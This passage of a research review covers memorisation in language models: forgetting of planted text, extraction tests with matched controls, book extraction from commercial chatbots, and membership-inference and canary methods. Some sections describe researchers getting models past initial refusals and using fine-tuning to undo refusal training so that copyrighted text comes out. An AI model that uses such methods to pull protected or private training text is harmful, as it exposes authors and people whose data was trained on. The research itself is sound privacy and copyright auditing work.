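Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion parameters in which the planted items appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. Their tests found no memorisation in the finished model when the items appeared only in the first quarter, whereas a model that saw them only in the last quarter retained more of them than one that saw them throughout. In snapshots taken during training, memorisation of items with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing, peaked after the last one and then declined. The late items were retained best even though the learning rate had by then fallen to about a quarter of its peak or less, so each copy probably changed the weights less than an early one would have.

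Earlier work had found this kind of forgetting in smaller models. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often image classifiers got a training example right and later got it wrong. The classifiers forgot some examples many times and never forgot others, and both groups were largely the same across different network designs. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the model has lost every trace of the example.

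In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues looked for such traces. They trained pairs of models, planted examples in the training data of one model in each pair, and then continued training both without those examples. They count an example as forgotten after a given number of steps if a chosen test for it succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as 50% for guessing between two options.

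In a speech-recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers stopped training on them. After 10,000 more steps, their exposure had fallen to 5.6, making them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries never used in training. Repeated and unusual examples stayed detectable for longer. In an image classifier, examples with ten copies were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than examples with one copy were after 200.

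Jagielski and colleagues also proved a result for a simple task, estimating an average by gradient descent. Two training runs start with opposite examples, *v* and −*v*, and then continue on randomly drawn data. After *k* more steps, the difference between the two distributions of possible models is at most

(2α / *k*) × *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

Here α sets how the difference is measured, and Σ describes how the ordinary data varies. The last factor is larger when *v* is unusual compared with that data. Doubling the number of later steps halves the limit, but no finite number of steps brings it to zero.

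This kind of forgetting depends on the tester not knowing the exact order of the data. In another experiment, the tester knew the whole training set and its order, so they could repeat the training with and without the example and see which result matched. This tester could still detect examples from early in training with 97% accuracy after many further passes through the data. As with the missing salary, detecting the example's remaining influence took a great deal of other information. Jagielski and colleagues therefore say that their tests cannot prove that forgetting happened.

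Forgotten items can come back without anyone planting them again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that researchers could extract some email addresses early in training, could not extract them later, and then could extract them again. Some returned when later training data contained fragments that overlapped with the address. Whether someone can extract a particular address can therefore depend on which snapshot of the model the developer releases.

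### Whether forgotten text is really gone

A relearning test can help distinguish information a model has lost from information it still holds but the other tests no longer detect. The idea comes from research on human memory. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) explains that people may relearn something faster than they first learned it, even when they can neither recall nor recognise it. Psychologists call this difference in speed "savings". For a model, relearning speed has to be compared with how fast a similar model that never saw the material learns it.

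*Lost but not erased* (2026) made this comparison with speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. These models relearned the first language in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from a third language took to learn it. This difference is modest and concerns a whole language, not any particular recording.

Individual facts can also become inaccessible before they disappear. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on new facts. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then declined for good. In a pretrained language model, they restored recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. The procedure didn't supply those facts again, so they must still have been in the model.

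Longer training can remove more of what a network has learned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examined networks trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then trained further on sequences that lacked some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using those rules, but at first they could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could. After much more training, this advantage remained only for the rule at the top of the grammar's hierarchy. The networks relearned several other rules more slowly than an untrained network would. Part of the change may therefore be that they had become harder to train, which would hide any remaining advantage.

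*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the privacy problem. It used models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses and then partly forgotten them during training on unrelated text. A further round of training raised the share of addresses that one model produced from 42% to 63%. The same change had no effect on a matched model that had never seen the addresses, so the change alone could not have supplied them. But recovery was much weaker when names and addresses were paired at random. Email addresses often follow from names, so a model may need to keep only part of an address to reconstruct the rest.

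None of these experiments shows what happened to the text that the Hubble models saw only in the first quarter of training. Wei and colleagues did not run a relearning test on that text, but they released their models, so someone else could. The test would train one of the early-quarter models and the matching model that never saw planted text on the same passages, and compare how quickly each learns them. Until then, the Hubble result shows that the tests used could no longer detect the text, but not that it had been erased.

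### What ordinary training leaves behind

Without special measures, a model retains some of its training texts and forgets others. A text is most likely to survive if the data contains many copies or near-copies of it relative to the amount of other data, if some of them come late in training, and if the model is large. Rarity has a less consistent effect. Jagielski and colleagues found that models forget unusual examples more slowly, but in Hubble, models memorised obscure books no better than popular ones, and the larger models memorised the popular ones slightly better. A text that appears once, early in training on hundreds of billions of tokens, will usually leave nothing that simple tests can detect. Someone who wants a particular text gone can't rely on this forgetting, because outsiders rarely know how many near-copies the training data contained or when the model last trained on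 one.

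## Recovering training text from released models

Planting experiments require control over the training data. People outside an AI company usually have only the finished model, and sometimes only a chat window. They can still check whether the model reproduces a text they suspect was in the training data.

### The standard test

Researchers usually take 100 tokens of a known text, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe this as the most common method both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. Fifty tokens is about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that researchers set this minimum to exclude coincidences. Each additional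 word multiplies the ways a sentence could continue, so chance matches quickly become rare as the length grows.

In most such tests, the model picks its most probable token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. The result is a yes or no, which can overstate or understate how likely the model is to produce the passage when used in other ways. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.87. Greedy decoding then reproduces the passage every time. But chatbots often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the chance of drawing all 50 correctly is 0.87⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose the model gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 1, but gives the remaining one 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. Greedy decoding never reproduces this passage, although someone who samples three times will probably get it.

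A probabilistic version of the test avoids the problem by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens. Anyone who has the weights can compute the product directly. If the product is *p*, the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. With *p* = 0.001, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 tries.

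### Can a model reproduce a text it never saw?

*How much do language models memorize?* argues that reproducing a text is poor evidence that a model memorised it, because with the right prompt people can get a language model to output almost any string, whether or not the string was in its training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether models could still complete text that had been deleted from their training data. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 150,000 documents. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data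 and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

Each new model is a reference model retrained without the item to be erased, at least if that item is the exact wording. A developer who used extraction to check such an erasure would still find that the model outputs much of the removed text.

Near-copies explain most of these cases. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a small random sample of the surviving sequences, and found near-copies of every one. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. About 1% of the sequences survived that filter, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a text without either a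 near-copy or a recognisable pattern to work from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up with a 1-billion-parameter model. Many of the texts that this model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce the effect deliberately. They took short texts too recent for existing models to have seen, replaced many of their tokens with random ones, and trained models only on the altered versions. With about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the original texts word for word. A search of that training data for long matching runs would have found nothing. A developer's assurance that a text "was not in the dataset" therefore depends on how the developer searched for it.

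### Comparing with texts the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-copies from the texts it treated as unseen, and that a model trained on a near-copy has seen the content. The two sides disagree less on this point than it seems, since Liu and colleagues themselves found the near-copies. Recitation can show that the weights hold the content, even if the model was trained only on a near-copy, but not that one particular file was in the dataset.

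To answer the objection that a clever prompt can bring out anything, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same procedure on matched controls. In a deliberately silly example, they asked a model to repeat passages. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from outside it. Someone who tested only the first group might have reported a 70% extraction rate.

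A published method for detecting memorisation has a similar problem. It searches for a prompt shorter than a given text that makes the model output that text, and counts success as memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested it with a relaxed version of its success criterion. It succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The prompt it found for Brunson's remark contained several of the remark's words. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

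To turn the comparison into a test, the tester scores the candidate passage and *N* controls in the same way, usually by the probability *p* described above. The result is a p-value (a different quantity from *p*):

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose there are 999 controls and 4 of them score at least as high as the candidate. The p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. If the candidate were another unseen text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top five five times in a thousand. A tester who had set a false-positive rate of 0.5% in advance would therefore claim that the model has memorised the passage. With 999 controls the p-value can't fall below 0.001, so a test with a threshold lower than that needs more controls.

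The guarantee covers one passage at a time. Someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the candidate. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would be without memorisation, the threshold is too low and false claims become more common. A control that was in the training data after all can raise the threshold, which is a safer error because it makes the test miss memorised passages rather than produce false claims.

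Good controls don't always exist. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction as controls and make a weaker claim.

### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to reproduce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

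| Length to reproduce | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the test's false-positive rate, measured on control passages that the model had never seen, is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 training passages and only one control. (The false-positive rate is 0.04% instead of 0.02% because the formula adds one to the count.) The one control contained text from the training data, so the true rate is lower.

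The researchers also tested for memorisation using the probability the model gave each continuation, instead of greedy decoding, and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. At that rate, a 10-token continuation counts as memorised only if its probability is above 0.95, because a good model can often guess ten ordinary tokens. For 50 tokens, a probability of about nine in a million is enough. After subtracting the expected false positives, the test found memorisation in 1.06% of the training passages at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50 tokens, about four times as many as greedy decoding had found at 50 tokens. The test found more memorisation with the longer continuations even though the model reproduced them much less often.

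### How much of a book is in the weights

Copyright disputes usually concern a particular book, so Cooper and colleagues tested four whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights. The books came from Books3, a collection that was part of the model's training data. The researchers moved a window through each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, and computed the probability that the model gave to each target.

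The control for each book was another by the same author, published after the training data ended. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, it was his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. A passage counted as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the control. The researchers first had to remove quotations of older works from the controls. The *Hunger Games* novel used as a control repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

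The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are this small because they are products of 50 probabilities, one for each token. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 38%, the product is about 10⁻²¹. The thresholds are still far above 10⁻²⁵⁰, the probability that a model choosing 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would reproduce a given passage.

| Book | Share memorised | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
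|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost nothing | not reported |

In *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

These figures have no false-positive rate. The windows overlap, so they aren't independent samples, and a single control book sets each threshold. A different control book might have contained a more predictable passage and so set a higher threshold. The last column gives some reassurance, because most of what counted as memorised would still count if the threshold were 100,000 times higher.

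A model may have memorised a passage that is still practically impossible to extract by sampling. If the probability of producing the passage is 10⁻²¹ per try, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, someone could recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each passage may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that score above the controls and that someone could obtain within a realistic number of tries.

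The 68.5% figure concerns what the weights hold, which matters if someone asks whether the model still contains the book, while the 12.3% figure concerns what a very persistent user could obtain.

Even the second figure depends on the user's access to the model. People who have the weights can use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, instead of sampling at random. Cooper and colleagues note that a related method recovers some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier work used beam search to extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short piece of the original.

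### Commercial models

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't release the weights, so outsiders usually can't compute these probabilities and have to rely on the chatbots' output. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, supplying only a short piece from the beginning of each book. Because the training data was secret, they relied on length to rule out coincidence, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

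The largest shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in a single run were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

Researchers extracted almost the complete text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright. Most of their experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. They mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, so the results for a typical book would probably be lower.

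Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because the settings differed across models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects where it stopped. Its weights might hold much more of the book or hardly any more.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused at first, though it later yielded the most text. A tester who had stopped at the refusal would have recorded no recovered text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, but this doesn't show that their weights held more training text.

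All four models are now old, and companies change their safeguards often. The researchers checked again in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results can't be assumed to apply to models released in 2026, which have different training data and safeguards.

### Refusal is not absence

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by a different group (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), provides more evidence that refusals can hide memorised text. The researchers compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta has released, the original and one trained to follow instructions. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in matching runs somewhere in the model's outputs. Coverage reached 92% for the original model and was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the instruction-trained version. After the researchers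 trained that version further on material that didn't include the tested books, its coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

The results suggest that instruction training had suppressed the text without removing it, but the coverage measure is disputed. Cooper, who also co-wrote the matched-controls paper and the study of commercial models, published a detailed criticism after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the results in copyright lawsuits.

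One problem is that the researchers counted a run of only five words as a match and pooled matches from 100 outputs for every excerpt. Another is that the prompts contained summaries of the passages, so a capable model, given the names and events in order, might produce a phrase from the book without having memorised it. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper also objects that the researchers didn't run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage to expect without memorisation.

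The criticism of short matches seems right. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* now includes a breakdown by length, in which 77% to 90% of the covered words are in runs of five to nine words. The paper also mentions two controls that use unrelated books, and these put chance matches well below the results. The controls should catch common phrases, but probably not phrases a model assembled from a summary.

The long matches are much harder to dismiss, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Before the further training, OpenAI's GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words in any of the 81 books. Afterwards, matching runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, a book that was not in the further training. Matches this long across so much of a novel cannot be coincidence, so the text must already have been in the weights when the model was failing to produce it. For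 at least some books, the evidence for suppression therefore does not depend on the disputed measure.

Output filters can also hide text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book. A tester who recorded only whether the text appeared would count this as a failed extraction, although it suggests that the model had started reproducing the text.

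### Training questions and images

Most extraction research concerns the huge web datasets that models train on first. Developers then train the models further on much smaller collections of questions and answers, which can be trade secrets. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples from one of these later stages.

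Comparing characters found almost no matches between generated and training text, even with small differences allowed. Comparing meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, found at least ten times as many. One generated mathematics question had the same numbers and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The two scored 0.70 for similarity of wording and 0.99 for similarity of meaning. An exact-match test would miss such cases.

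However, their main results lack matched controls, which matters more when matches are judged by meaning than by exact wording. An ordinary school mathematics question will resemble at least one of the 939,000 examples even if the model that generated it has memorised nothing.

The results for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers, are more convincing. A model trained this way reproduced some of its practice questions word for word. This surprised Barbero and colleagues, because the training rewards answers and doesn't directly teach the model to repeat questions. They also found that the probability of the model producing some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ before the practice to 10⁻⁵ after it, which suggests that the practice itself caused the increase.

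Image generators can also reproduce their training data, as in the experiment with repeated pictures in the previous section. As with questions, it is hard to judge whether two pictures are "the same", so this judgment also needs a comparison with pictures from outside the training set.

### What success proves and failure doesn't

When a model reproduces a long passage much more readily than matched controls, the passage or a near-copy was in its training data, and the weights hold information about it. The same does not necessarily hold for the rest of the book. Ahmed and colleagues recovered four books almost whole. For the other books, they claim only that the text they recovered was in the training data.

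A successful extraction also doesn't show where the developer got the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two large web datasets for the longest passages it had recovered. Of those longer than 150 words, about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation, compared with about 90% when it required an exact match. Much of the text was therefore available on ordinary websites, but nearly all the books are also in known pirate collections, so complete copies remain a plausible source.

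A failed extraction is much less informative than a successful one. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, yet the test extracted almost none of it. The model may have kept too little of the book to matter, or the test may have missed what it kept. In other cases the prompt may be too short, the model may refuse, a filter may block the output, or the tester may give up too early. The result looks the same in all these cases as it does when the model never contained the text.

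In the Wikipedia experiment, the standard 50-token test failed on 4,963 of the 5,000 passages that were definitely in the training data, and on 4,999 of the 5,000 controls. A failure is only strong evidence that a passage is absent if those two rates are far apart (a later section works this out), and here they differ by less than one percentage point. A developer who removes an ordinary article and then finds that the model can't recite it has probably learned very little, because the model probably couldn't recite it before.

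## Testing statistically whether a record was used

Training on a passage may make a model slightly better at predicting it, even if the model can't reproduce it word for word. Membership tests are designed to detect that difference. Researchers call a record a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it wasn't.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest test compares the model's loss on the record with a chosen threshold. Training lowers a model's loss on its training data, so the tester classifies the record as training data if the loss is below the threshold.

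As in the canary experiments, loss also depends on how predictable a record is, so a tester who uses the same loss threshold for every record mostly separates predictable records from unpredictable ones.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, judge each record against itself. In their test, LiRA (short for "likelihood ratio attack"), the tester trains many comparison models of the same kind as the target model. Each trains on a random half of a dataset, so about half of them train on the record in question and half don't. The tester computes how confidently each comparison model predicts the record, rescales these scores so that they roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to each group. Then:

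likelihood ratio = density of the target's score under the "with" curve / density under the "without" curve

Suppose the models trained without a record average a score of 3.0 on it, those trained with it average 3.4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target model scores 3.5, the ratio is about 20, meaning that this score is about 20 times as likely from a model trained with the record as from one trained without it. If the record were so easy that both groups averaged 3.5 with the same spread, the ratio would be 1 and the same score would be no evidence that the record was used.

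### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The test could therefore confidently identify some images the model hadn't trained on, but none that it had.

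Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. An example adapted from Carlini and colleagues compares two tests on 100,000 patients. The first is always right about 100 known patients and guesses for the rest, so it is right 50.05% of the time overall. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each patient. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

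A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members that a test catches when its threshold is strict enough to flag very few non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold caught none of the members in the image experiment, and LiRA caught 8.4%. This result isn't apparent from their average accuracies, which were about 60% and 64%.

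Many studies report only the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. This equals the area under a plot of the test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC is convenient for comparing tests, but it includes performance at thresholds that flag half of all non-members, where a positive result is too unreliable to show that a record was used.

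### How well the tests work on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires so many comparison models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether tests that use less computation had done badly on language models because the tests were weak or because there was little to detect.

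LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC was only between 0.547 and 0.699 on models trained in the typical way, with one pass through about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Increasing the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Departing from typical training could raise it above 0.7. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

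Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues couldn't realistically extract any of those 713 from the model. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The Hubble models, with their randomly planted texts, show how detection depends on repetition. Wei and colleagues ran the loss test on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with these AUCs:

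| Copies in training | Obscure books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The passages in the top row were certainly in the training data. Yet someone who compared one of the book passages with an unseen passage, and guessed that the model had trained on the one with the lower loss, would be right only 54% of the time. More elaborate tests that also use only the model itself did little better, reaching at most 58%. When such a test finds nothing unusual about a passage, that is almost no evidence that the model didn't train on it.

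### Stronger tests in 2026

The largest recent improvement is in tests for fine-tuning data, the small and often private datasets on which developers train an existing model further. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. For each one, they compare the probability that the fine-tuned model and the original model give to the correct token. If the total rise in probability is much larger than the total fall, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

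On a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this test identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test. With news articles, it identified 82.6% of members when fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights, but only 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These results don't carry over to pretraining, where a web page may appear once among trillions of tokens.

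The most informative experiment on text seen once is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose training data and order are public. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and replaced some of the original text with the chosen documents. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order, but without these documents, so it could serve as the retrained reference model.

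In 4,832 of the pairs, the chosen document was new to the model and appeared once. Training on it raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner's. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. A single exposure therefore does have an influence. Whether a tester can detect it depends on what they can compare the model with:

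| What the tester has besides the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (loss only) | 0.519 |
| A public snapshot from before this stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained without the documents, in a different order | 0.745 |
| A model trained without the documents, in the same order | 0.767 |

Even under the conditions in the last row, which no real tester could achieve, the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score that allows for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. The effect of training varied so much between documents that members and non-members overlapped heavily. If only 0.2% of the tested documents had been members, more than 99 of every 100 that the simpler score flagged would have been non-members.

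Some kinds of document were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind, the simpler score identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also raised the rate for papers, to about 41% at four copies and 79% at eight, though these figures are based on only about 100 pairs each.

Collections are easier to test than single documents because random differences between documents average out. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on the chosen documents, at a 5% false-positive rate. A tester with only the public snapshot for comparison would need 87. A publisher with a large archive may therefore be able to show that its documents were used when the author of a single article could not, but only if the publisher also has suitable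 unseen documents for comparison.

### Successes that had nothing to do with training

Papers have reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8 for ordinary pretrained models. Many of these papers used articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer articles as non-members. Only the newer articles mention recent events, so the two groups differ in ways unrelated to training.

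*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on one popular benchmark of this kind, which compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. A simple classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the "members" at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best membership test on the benchmark. A high score on this benchmark therefore didn't show that a test had detected anything in the model.

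Filtering can cause a similar problem. Some researchers remove non-members that overlap with the training data, so that no "unseen" text is a near-copy of a seen one. If they don't apply the same filter to the members, the two groups end up with different kinds of text. On some parts of one benchmark filtered this way, a word-counting classifier distinguished members from non-members with an AUC of up to 0.86.

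Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by using a snapshot of a model from the middle of training. They compare text used in training just before the snapshot with text used just after it. Because developers shuffle the data beforehand, the two sets differ only by chance, apart from whether the model has seen them. On this benchmark, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly better than guessing. The margin of error was too large to rule out the AUC of 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues measured with the loss test, so the two studies don't conflict.

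A test can also wrongly flag a record that was not used in training because it resembles one that was. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) looked for unused records that closely resembled those a test had correctly flagged. They took similar examples from other public datasets, generated some, and altered others until the model represented them in nearly the same way as the flagged records. The false-positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole.

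Rezaei and Liu imagine a court case in which an auditor tells a judge that a company trained on certain private photographs, and that the test has a very low false-positive rate. The company then produces many similar photographs that it can't have used, and the test flags those too. Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearm matching, where examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% in studies that always included the right gun, but 1.5% in a study that didn't. They conclude that current tests can show that a model has memorised some group of similar records, but can't reliably show which of them it trained on.

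The OLMo experiment showed the same problem in text. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues planted, and the model became better at predicting other scientific papers that it had never seen. The probability it gave to the tokens in those unseen papers rose by about 4%, compared with the 2% gain from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers wouldn't have helped, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out.

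### Why a membership test normally can't prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better controls can't fully repair these tests. To persuade a judge, the owner of a text has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had left the text out. The false-positive rate that matters is therefore

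Pr[the test flags this text in a model trained without it]

The probability is over all the models that the developer's training process might have produced without the text. Estimating it requires training such models. An outsider can't do this because the developer keeps the training data and methods secret, and for a large model it would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

Instead, testers usually measure how often the test flags other texts in the one model that exists. This rate can be very different from the true false-positive rate for the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without that text would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text gets a loss of 1 in all of them. A tester who flags any loss below 0.5 will find no false positives among the other texts. But the test would flag the text in question in half of the models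 trained without it, so its true false-positive rate is 50%.

This example is artificial, but similar difficulties arise in practice. Texts from after the training cutoff differ from older ones. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it only helps owners who published in that short period. The developer may also have stopped collecting their texts months before the cutoff.

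An author's unpublished drafts on the same subject are also a flawed comparison, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign a much higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. The test would then give false evidence that the model had trained on the books.

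*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of flagged records that were not in the training data. The guarantee assumes that the tester has other data from the same distribution as the training data. That may be reasonable when a hospital helps audit its own model, but in a dispute over a secret dataset, the tester doesn't know that distribution.

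The argument by Zhang and colleagues is strongest when the training data is secret and the difference in loss is small. Researchers who control the training data can measure the false-positive rate properly, as Hayes and colleagues did, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests used this way. The matched controls used for extraction also come from outside the training process, so in principle the same objection applies to them. But a long passage may be many thousands of times more probable than any control, so that result can survive an imperfect match, while an imperfect match could account for all of the difference in a membership test that depends on a 2% gap.

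### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

An owner can get a sound test by introducing randomness before publication. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of a web page, where readers won't see it but software that collects training data will. Later, the newspaper computes a model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If it concludes that the model was trained on the page only when the published string has the lowest loss, its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000.

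The reason is simple. If the published string had no effect on the model, the model would have been the same whichever string the newspaper had drawn. One of the 1,000 strings has the lowest loss in that model, and the chance that the newspaper happened to draw that one is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the tester decides in advance to accept any of the *k* lowest losses among *N* candidates,

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

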